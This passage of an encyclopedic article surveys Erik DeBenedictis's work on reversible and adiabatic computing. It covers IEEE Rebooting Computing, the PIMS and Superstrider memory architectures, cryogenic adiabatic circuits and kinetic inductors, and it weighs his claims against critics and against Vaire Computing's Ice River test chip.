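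DeBenedictis and his colleagues applied the same method to an artificial synapse whose input nearly always matches what it has already stored, so its stored value rarely changes. If the value changes once in 1,000 operations, the minimum heat released is 0.0058 kT. The synapse is irreversible, yet in theory it can run far below 1 kT. To prove that reversible computing works, an experimenter who measured such low heat would also have to show that the circuit's operations would release more heat if they were irreversible.

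Money was another obstacle. DeBenedictis said in 2014 that he knew of no one with funding for reversible computing. His colleague Frank (2018) recalled in *Back to the Future* that some reviewers at science agencies had found the subject too practical, while industry found it too radical. Funding had improved a little by then, since Sandia was paying for Frank's work.

### IEEE Rebooting Computing

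DeBenedictis found a larger audience for these ideas in Rebooting Computing, an initiative of the IEEE, the main professional body for electrical engineers. It began in 2012 as a working group to rethink the whole computer, from its devices to its user interface. The computer scientist Peter Denning had already used the name for a project on computing education. IEEE credits Tom Conte, a computer architect at Georgia Tech, with coming up with it independently, and Denning agreed to share it.

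Conte led the initiative with Elie Track, a specialist in superconducting electronics. They wanted to restore exponential growth in computing performance, and focused mainly on energy efficiency, security and the human-machine interface. The initiative held invitation-only summits from 2013 and its first open conference in San Diego in October 2016. It also ran an image recognition contest that scored entrants on accuracy and energy use. A 2015 agreement with the ITRS, on which DeBenedictis had served since 2005, led to a new roadmap that covered computer architecture as well as transistors.

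DeBenedictis was an early participant in IEEE Rebooting Computing but not a founder. Conte and Track presented the initiative in IEEE.tv's *IEEE Future Directions* (2013), and IEEE Computer Society's *IEEE Rebooting Computing Launches Initiative to Rethink the Computer* (2015) lists only them as co-chairs. By late 2014, DeBenedictis was using material from the initiative's second summit. An October 2015 biographical note in R&D World's *Three Scenarios for the Evolution of Exascale Computing* (2015) uses only the words "participates in" to describe his role. Just before the San Diego conference, The Next Platform's *IEEE Reboots, Scans for Future Architectures* still listed only Conte and Track as leaders.

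Electronics360's *Help Define the Future of Computing* (2018) lists DeBenedictis as one of five chairs, so he probably became a co-chair between late 2016 and October 2018. IEEE Computer Society's *Task Force on Rebooting Computing (TFRC)* (2021) lists only Conte and Track as "founding co-chairs".

DeBenedictis, Conte and Track guest-edited the December 2015 issue of *Computer*, the IEEE Computer Society's magazine. From 2016, DeBenedictis coordinated the magazine's column on rebooting computing, which covered subjects ranging from reversible logic to the processor security flaws Meltdown and Spectre. In 2018 he also led an IEEE effort to develop ways of measuring quantum computers.

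In the R&D World article, he compared three ways to improve supercomputers beyond an exaflops. A transistor that worked at much lower voltage would run existing software unchanged and save a factor of 10 to 100, but nobody had one. Specialised processors were already available, but they required reprogramming and were useless for functions their designers had left out. Stacking chips in three dimensions fell between these two options, and he used it as the basis of his own design at Sandia.

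### A computer inside its memory

Manufacturers could already stack memory in dozens of layers. Stacking logic was harder because of the cooling problem that had limited DeBenedictis's supercomputers in 2004. He proposed to solve it by slowing the clock. In an ideal adiabatic circuit, the energy lost per operation is proportional to the clock rate, f, so power is proportional to f². With four times as many devices at half the clock rate, each device uses a quarter of the power, so the total power stays the same while computation doubles. In general, N times as many devices can do √N times as much computation at the same total power.

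DeBenedictis (2014), in *A different way to formulate computing*, called this "optimal adiabatic scaling" and based it on cost. Suppose a chip running at clock rate f costs A to buy and Cf² to power over its lifetime, and performs Bf operations. Operations per dollar are then Bf / (A + Cf²), which is highest when Cf² equals A, meaning the buyer spends as much on electricity as on the chip. If the purchase cost halves every three years, the best clock rate falls by a factor of √2 in that time, and operations per dollar rise by the same factor. That is slower than Moore's law, but it can continue without any improvement in the transistor. His long-term example went from 10^10 devices at 3 gigahertz to 10^15 at 10 megahertz, for about 300 times as much computation at the same 100 watts.

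An ordinary computer would gain little from this, because its one processor would become slower while its memory grew. DeBenedictis therefore spread small arithmetic units throughout the memory, in a design he called Processor-In-Memory-and-Storage, or PIMS. It suited neural networks, which spend much of their time multiplying a list of inputs by a table of weights. The weights stay in place while the inputs move past in one direction and the partial sums in the other. Each unit multiplies the passing input by its stored weight and adds the result to the passing sum. The program can skip weights that are zero.

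The memory would also save energy by passing its charge back and forth through an inductor instead of turning it into heat. An experiment had shown that this gave an 85-fold saving in one type of memory. *Scaling Beyond Moore's Law with Processor-In-Memory-and-Storage (PIMS)* (DeBenedictis, 2015) estimated the power needed for a network the size of a human brain, with 10^15 synapses of 12 bits each. Its figures imply that each synapse updates about 20 times a second.

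| | Memory energy per synapse | Logic energy per synapse | Total power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia GTX 750 Ti graphics card | About 1,000,000 fJ | Ignored | 20.8 MW |
| Arithmetic inside ordinary memory | 552 fJ | 1.3 fJ | 11.1 kW |
| Arithmetic inside energy-recycling memory | 10.9 fJ | 1.3 fJ | 244 W |

(A femtojoule, fJ, is 10^-15 joules.)

Most of the saving comes from moving the arithmetic to the data, which cuts the power nearly 1,900-fold. Recycling the memory's energy cuts it a further 45-fold. The total is close to the 80,000-fold improvement in cost per operation given in *Scaling to Nanotechnology Limits with the PIMS Computer Architecture* (2015), though the table covers only energy, not hardware prices. The table also assumes an experimental low-voltage transistor. With ordinary CMOS logic, the power rises to 653 watts and the improvement over the graphics card drops to about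 32,000-fold. The comparison also puts the graphics card at a disadvantage by assuming that it fetches a weight again for every use, whereas a GPU that processes many inputs together can use each weight several times per fetch.

Cook reported in *PIMS* that putting a conventional processor in memory saved a good deal of energy but improved performance only about tenfold. The project's team turned to a different machine, Superstrider, designed for memory chips stacked on a layer of logic. It was meant for large tables that are mostly zeros, where the next number needed could be almost anywhere in memory.

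*Superstrider Associative Array Architecture*, by DeBenedictis, Cook and colleagues, arranges the rows of memory as a branching tree. Each row holds about 256 records and has a dividing value. Smaller records belong down one branch and larger ones down the other. When 256 new records reach a full row, the logic sorts all 512. At least 256 of them must belong on the same side, so it sends 256 from that side down their branch and keeps the rest in the row. Each batch therefore visits one row per level, whereas an ordinary method would soon scatter it across almost the entire tree. A final clean-up moves any misplaced records to their proper places.

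In simulations with 27 million randomly placed records, Superstrider read 1/121 as many memory rows as a conventional processor. It was at least 50 times as fast with the memory connections of 2017, and more than 1,000 times as fast in some versions with much wider connections. The conventional processor in this comparison had no cache, the small fast memory that normally holds recently used data. Omitting the cache is reasonable for random data, which a program seldom uses twice in quick succession, but a cache would help with more orderly tables. The team proposed to build Superstrider first on reprogrammable chips, whose slower circuits would reduce the 50-fold gain.

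## Independent work on low-energy circuits for cold electronics

By the end of 2019, DeBenedictis had left Sandia and was working in Albuquerque as Zettaflops, LLC. The SC20 conference listed him in 2020 as the company's principal, a lead of IEEE's Quantum Initiative, and editor-in-chief of *IEEE Transactions on Quantum Engineering*. He has also applied to patent his circuits. A US application published in May 2024, *Managing energy in computation with reversible circuits*, includes designs for the shared wires that carry data around a reversible chip. If the patent office grants it, he could profit from the technology his papers recommend.

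His papers from this period concern very cold electronics, where wasted energy is unusually expensive.

### Adiabatic circuits beside cold qubits

Qubits, the components that hold a quantum computer's data, often work only at about 15 millikelvin, just above absolute zero. Electronics at room temperature usually control them through long wires, and each wire brings heat and noise into the refrigerator. A machine with many more qubits would need some of its control electronics inside the refrigerator, typically at a stage held at 4 kelvin.

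An ideal refrigerator multiplies the energy a circuit uses by 300/T, where T is the circuit's temperature in kelvin. The multiplier is 75 at 4 K and 20,000 at 15 millikelvin. For real refrigerators, DeBenedictis put it at about 1,000 at 4 K and at least 1,000,000 at 15 millikelvin.

He found neither of the available technologies satisfactory. Josephson junctions, which are superconducting switches, use very little energy but take up about 10,000 times the chip area of transistors. Cold CMOS is compact, but he wrote that it uses about 10,000 times as much energy per operation as Josephson junctions, although the figures in his worked example give a factor of 400. In his 2019 paper, he proposed adding a third option, adiabatic circuits.

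A CMOS gate loses ½CV² because it connects a wire at zero volts straight to the full supply voltage. An adiabatic circuit connects the wire while it and the supply are at the same voltage, then ramps the supply up slowly enough for the wire's voltage to follow. If the ramp lasts for time t, the current I is CV/t. A transistor with resistance R turns I²R into heat for that time, so the loss is C²V²R/t, or ½CV² × 2RC/t. When t is 1,000 times RC, the loss is 0.2% of ½CV². The rest flows back to the supply when the voltage ramps down.

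At room temperature this saves no energy unless the supply can store the returned energy and reuse it, and DeBenedictis wrote that such supplies "were never perfected". He got around the problem by keeping the supply outside the refrigerator. If a cold CMOS circuit turns one joule of signal energy into heat at 4 K, the refrigerator uses about 1,000 joules of electricity to remove it. An adiabatic circuit would leave only 0.002 joules in the cold, which would take 2 joules to remove, and send the other 0.998 joules to room temperature, where they can turn into heat without passing through the refrigerator. The total is about 3 joules.

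His example used 2LAL, a family of adiabatic circuits that needs only four power wires, however large the circuit. Each wire carries a ramped voltage that serves as both clock and power supply, and each voltage runs a quarter of a cycle behind the previous one.

The drawback is speed. DeBenedictis dealt with it as he had in his earlier work on memory, by using many more gates at a slower clock. He imagined a chip with a million superconducting gates in one layer, which dissipate 160 microwatts, and allowed the transistors in the layer below the same amount:

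| Transistor layer | Gates | Clock | Switching power | Leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cold CMOS | 1,000 | 4 GHz | 160 µW | not given |
| Adiabatic, step 1 | 10,000 | 400 MHz | 160 µW | 0.0167 µW |
| Adiabatic, step 2 | 1 million | 40 MHz | 160 µW | 1.67 µW |
| Adiabatic, step 3 | 100 million | 4 MHz | 160 µW | 167 µW |

Each tenfold cut in clock rate allows 100 times as many gates. The first step increases the number only tenfold because DeBenedictis assumed that an adiabatic gate is ten times as complex as a CMOS gate. In the last row, the layer performs 100 times as many gate operations per second as the CMOS version.

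Leakage, the small current that passes through a transistor even when it is off, ends the progression. He estimated that it dissipates 1.67 picowatts per gate at any clock rate. With 100 million gates, leakage adds 167 microwatts, bringing the layer's total dissipation to about 327 microwatts. A fourth step, with 10 billion gates, would lose about 100 times as much power to leakage as it used for switching.

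The slow gates would serve mainly as memory, which cold electronics lacked. A shift register, a chain of cells that pass their contents along at each clock tick, could deliver a gigabyte per second at 4 MHz if it handled 2,000 bits at a time. DeBenedictis also planned to use a shift register to reconfigure the fast superconducting gates, so that the same bulky gates could do four jobs in turn: calibrating the qubits, initialising them, running the calculation and reading out the answer. The register would hold a set of settings for each job. Changing sets takes one tick, or 250 nanoseconds, while the calculation might last 100 microseconds.

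All of this existed only on paper. His simulations of 2LAL used an older kind of transistor at room temperature and showed at most a 1,000-fold advantage over CMOS, at only 200 kHz. He expected cooling to reduce leakage and raise the advantage to perhaps 100,000-fold. He also wrote that nobody knew how far leakage would fall if manufacturers designed transistors for the purpose.

### The missing power supply

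In *Kinetic Inductors Enable Reversible Logic* (2026), DeBenedictis returned to the energy-recycling power supply that the 2019 design had avoided. He counted about a dozen research programmes that had made adiabatic test chips. Many of the chips worked as expected, but none led to a product. He saw signs of an "infinite loop", in which critics blame leakage, chip area or poor design tools, the backers of the next project accept these as known risks, and the next chip gets no further than the last. He considered the inductor the main obstacle.

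An energy-recycling supply is usually a resonator, which passes energy back and forth between the logic circuit's capacitance and an inductor, often a coil of wire, as in DeBenedictis's earlier memory design. The wire's resistance turns some of that energy into heat on every swing. Engineers rate a resonator by its Q, which is √(L/C)/R for an inductance L, capacitance C and resistance R, and a higher Q means a smaller loss. DeBenedictis took Q as the largest factor by which recycling could reduce a chip's energy use. This is a reasonable approximation, but the exact factor depends on how the clock voltage swings.

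He tried this on a hypothetical chip of one square centimetre that draws 100 watts at 1 volt and 1 GHz. From P = ½CV²f, its effective capacitance is 0.2 microfarads. He adjusted this for leakage and idle areas, divided it among four clocks, and covered the chip with inductors small enough to resonate at 1 GHz. With copper wire up to 10 micrometres thick, a zigzag inductor had a Q of 5.98 and a spiral one 13.15. If nothing else lost energy, the chip could improve by at most those factors. He cited a rule of thumb that customers want a tenfold improvement before they abandon an established technology, which only the spiral inductor could offer.

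The calculation explains less about the earlier chips than he suggests, because it applies to inductors built on top of the logic, and by his own account nearly all the earlier projects used external ones. He also dates the first recognition of the inductor problem to 1993, although he had set the condition that a project should identify a limitation nobody had described in print. His contribution is a way to calculate, before anyone makes a chip, whether its inductors will be adequate.

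His remedy is the kinetic inductor, a superconducting component that stores energy in the motion of its charge carriers. It loses no energy to wire resistance, and it does not rely on a magnetic field that spreads into the surrounding space, so designers can pack kinetic inductors closely together. A layer made by SeeQC, a superconducting chip manufacturer, has an inductance of 8.5 picohenries per square and can carry 2.5 milliamps per micrometre of width. By the formula ½LI², each square millimetre can store about 27 picojoules. Recycling that energy a billion times a second corresponds to 27 milliwatts.

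The number of layers a chip needs depends on its power. Horse Ridge, Intel's controller chip for qubits, measures 4 by 4 millimetres and dissipates 10 to 165 milliwatts at 4 K. One layer of that size could handle 425 milliwatts at 1 GHz. A larger, one-square-centimetre controller running at 100 MHz and 0.4 to 0.5 volts would need one or two layers. An NVIDIA B200, an AI chip that uses around a kilowatt, would need hundreds.

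DeBenedictis suggested making such a stack the way manufacturers make flash memory, by depositing all the layers first and then patterning them together. Neighbouring layers would carry current in opposite directions, because otherwise their combined magnetic field might destroy the superconductivity. Nobody has built one yet.

### Four inductors and a 30-fold gain

The proposed supply joins four inductors in a ring, and the logic circuit provides the capacitance at each corner. Energy circulating round the ring produces the four clocks 2LAL needs without switching any transistors. The clocks are smooth waves, each a quarter of a cycle behind the last. Resistors connect the ring to an outside source that replaces lost energy. A large chip could have many rings side by side, so that power travels only a few micrometres from an inductor to the logic below.

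The logic is a difficult load to drive because its capacitance changes with the data. A wire may draw on one clock when it carries a 1 and on the opposite clock when it carries a 0, so the load on each corner varies from cycle to cycle and disturbs the waves. The resistors damp these disturbances but lose some energy. DeBenedictis simulated the effect by varying the capacitances at random. The logic and resistors together lost about 1/30 of the energy that entered the circuit, which he described as an approximately 30-fold improvement in efficiency.

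That figure depends mostly on his assumption that the logic drains the stored energy in 20 nanoseconds, or 20 clock cycles; he did not simulate the losses of a real logic circuit. With that value, the logic's losses alone limit the gain to about 40. The resistors lost about one-seventh as much as the logic, which brings the gain down towards 30. If he had assumed 10 nanoseconds, the gain would have been roughly half as large. The simulation is better evidence for the narrower point that random changes in the load need not waste much energy.

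He also used the energy entering the reversible circuit to estimate what a CMOS chip would use. This favours the reversible design, because a CMOS wire uses energy only when its value changes, while an adiabatic circuit charges and discharges wires on every cycle. His planning equations include a correction factor for the extra size of reversible circuits, but he left it at 1, meaning no increase, and called for more research. DeBenedictis made no chip for this work, but he proposed a series of increasingly complex ones, starting at 4 K.

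### The cost of cooling

A qubit controller has to be cold anyway, so refrigeration multiplies the energy use of the old and new designs by the same factor, and a 30-fold saving stays 30-fold. DeBenedictis notes that even here the saving would apply only to the digital logic, not to the controller's analogue circuits. He also expects the smooth clocks to disturb the qubits less than the abrupt switching of CMOS, though no experiment has yet shown this in a working controller.

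An AI chip or an ordinary processor could run at room temperature, so the energy used by a cold replacement has to include refrigeration. At 4 K, cooling multiplies energy use by 1,000, so a chip that needs 30 times less energy than the one it replaces would use 33 times more in total. Even an ideal refrigerator, which would multiply energy use by 75, would cancel the gain.

Cooling does bring a second saving. DeBenedictis expects cold transistors to work at 0.4 volts instead of 1 volt, and because energy depends on V², that reduces it 6.25-fold. Together with recycling, the saving is about 188-fold. He also considers superconductors that work at higher temperatures, perhaps at 77 K, where liquid nitrogen can do the cooling. The ideal cost there is only a factor of 3.9. If real refrigerators fall as far short of the ideal at 77 K as at 4 K, the practical cost is about 52. The energy drawn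 from the wall, with an ordinary chip at room temperature as 1, is then:

| Saving on the chip | At 4 K | At 77 K |
|---|---|---|
| Recycling only, 30-fold | 33 | 1.7 |
| Recycling and lower voltage, 188-fold | 5.3 | 0.3 |

Only the last combination beats the ordinary chip, and it depends on an assumed recycling gain, a large cut in voltage, and inductors that nobody has yet combined with logic at that temperature. The paper gives no refrigeration budget for its room-temperature cases. At 4 K, a device needs a much larger advantage to offset cooling. *Remarkably close to the minimum permitted by physics* (Amir, 2026) described a superconducting memory bit with a claimed million-fold advantage over today's chips, which would still be 1,000-fold after dividing by 1,000 for cooling.

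### Other reasons the test chips stalled

Better inductors would not resolve several of the critics' objections. Thornton (2026), in *RENESIS*, divides the energy an adiabatic circuit loses per cycle into three parts. One shrinks as the ramp gets longer, one stays fixed, and one, leakage, grows, so past a certain point, slowing the circuit makes it less efficient. Most adiabatic families also carry every signal on two wires, one for the value and one for its opposite, which roughly doubles the number of transistors.

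Design tools are another weakness. Engineers still lay out most adiabatic circuits by hand, which is practical for an adder but hardly for a processor. Thornton's program converts an ordinary circuit design into a reversible adiabatic one and tries to minimise its energy. Its optional improvements helped 15 of 19 test circuits, though the typical circuit still used 91% as much energy as it did without them. These results exclude losses in the power supply, which Thornton warns can cancel the saving. DeBenedictis makes a similar argument.

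The fixed losses are the most direct challenge to his diagnosis. In *Evaluating Positive Feedback Adiabatic Logic in 16nm FinFET with a Realistic Power-Clock*, Łukowski, Pyrzowski and Todri-Sanial (2026) simulated this logic family, PFAL, using modern transistors. With an ideal supply that had no inductor, the simplest gate used at best about one-fifth as much energy as its CMOS equivalent, and a four-bit comparator used slightly less than half as much. The transistor that returns charge to the supply switches off when the voltage gets too low, leaving the remaining charge behind, and a slower ramp does not help. Even a perfect inductor would therefore leave PFAL far short of a 30-fold gain.

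That result does not apply directly to 2LAL, whose switches pair two types of transistor and so avoid this particular loss. Reversible circuits in general may have no fixed minimum energy loss, though Frank and Shukla (2021), in *Quantum Foundations of Classical Reversible Computing*, left open how much energy such circuits must lose at a given speed.

The PFAL study also contains evidence that supports DeBenedictis's position. Łukowski and colleagues designed a realistic supply with external inductors, assuming a Q of 20. It used 0.8 to 1.3 milliwatts at 3 GHz with nothing connected to it. It could drive about 1,000 simple gates without much distortion. If each gate used about as much energy per cycle as in their most favourable test, the gates together would need only about 0.3 milliwatts, less than the supply would waste. The fivefold gain does not include this loss.

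### Vaire's energy-recycling chip

The best recent test in silicon comes from Vaire Computing, a London start-up founded in 2021. Michael Frank, DeBenedictis's former colleague at Sandia, is its Senior Scientist. Kahn (2025) reported in May the company's claim that its technology could halve the electricity many computations need. Clarke explained in *Vaire tips ‘reversible computing’ circuit that recycles 50% of energy* that this figure came from simulation. The engineers had worked mostly on the resonator and kept the logic simple, with shift registers and adders.

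The finished chip, Ice River, used about 30% less energy than a conventional chip doing the same computation, according to Science News' *This experimental computer chip reuses energy*. Frank told the magazine that it was the first to put reversible logic and a resonant supply on the same chip. It is therefore an exception to the earlier projects DeBenedictis described, which he said relied on external inductors.

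Quantum Zeitgeist's *Vaire A British Startup Validates Reversible Computing*, which summarises a report in EE Times, gives separate results for two parts of the chip at 500 MHz. Energy use fell by a factor of 1.77 when the resonator drove a bank of plain capacitors and by 1.41 when it drove an adder. The second figure matches the 30% saving. The capacitors perform no logic, yet the chip used 56% as much energy as a conventional circuit to charge them, compared with 71% for the adder. Most of the losses therefore seem to arise in the resonator and its wiring, although they cannot be separated exactly because the two loads differ. That supports DeBenedictis's emphasis on the power supply, but not necessarily on the inductor, since Vaire has not published a full breakdown.

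DeBenedictis told Science News that Vaire was "much closer" to a useful reversible chip than anyone before it, but that it had "a challenge ahead". The company is aiming for 1 GHz and more efficient logic in its next chip. In April 2026, Peddie still described Vaire's silicon as a proof of concept in *Vaire Computing bets on reversible chips*.
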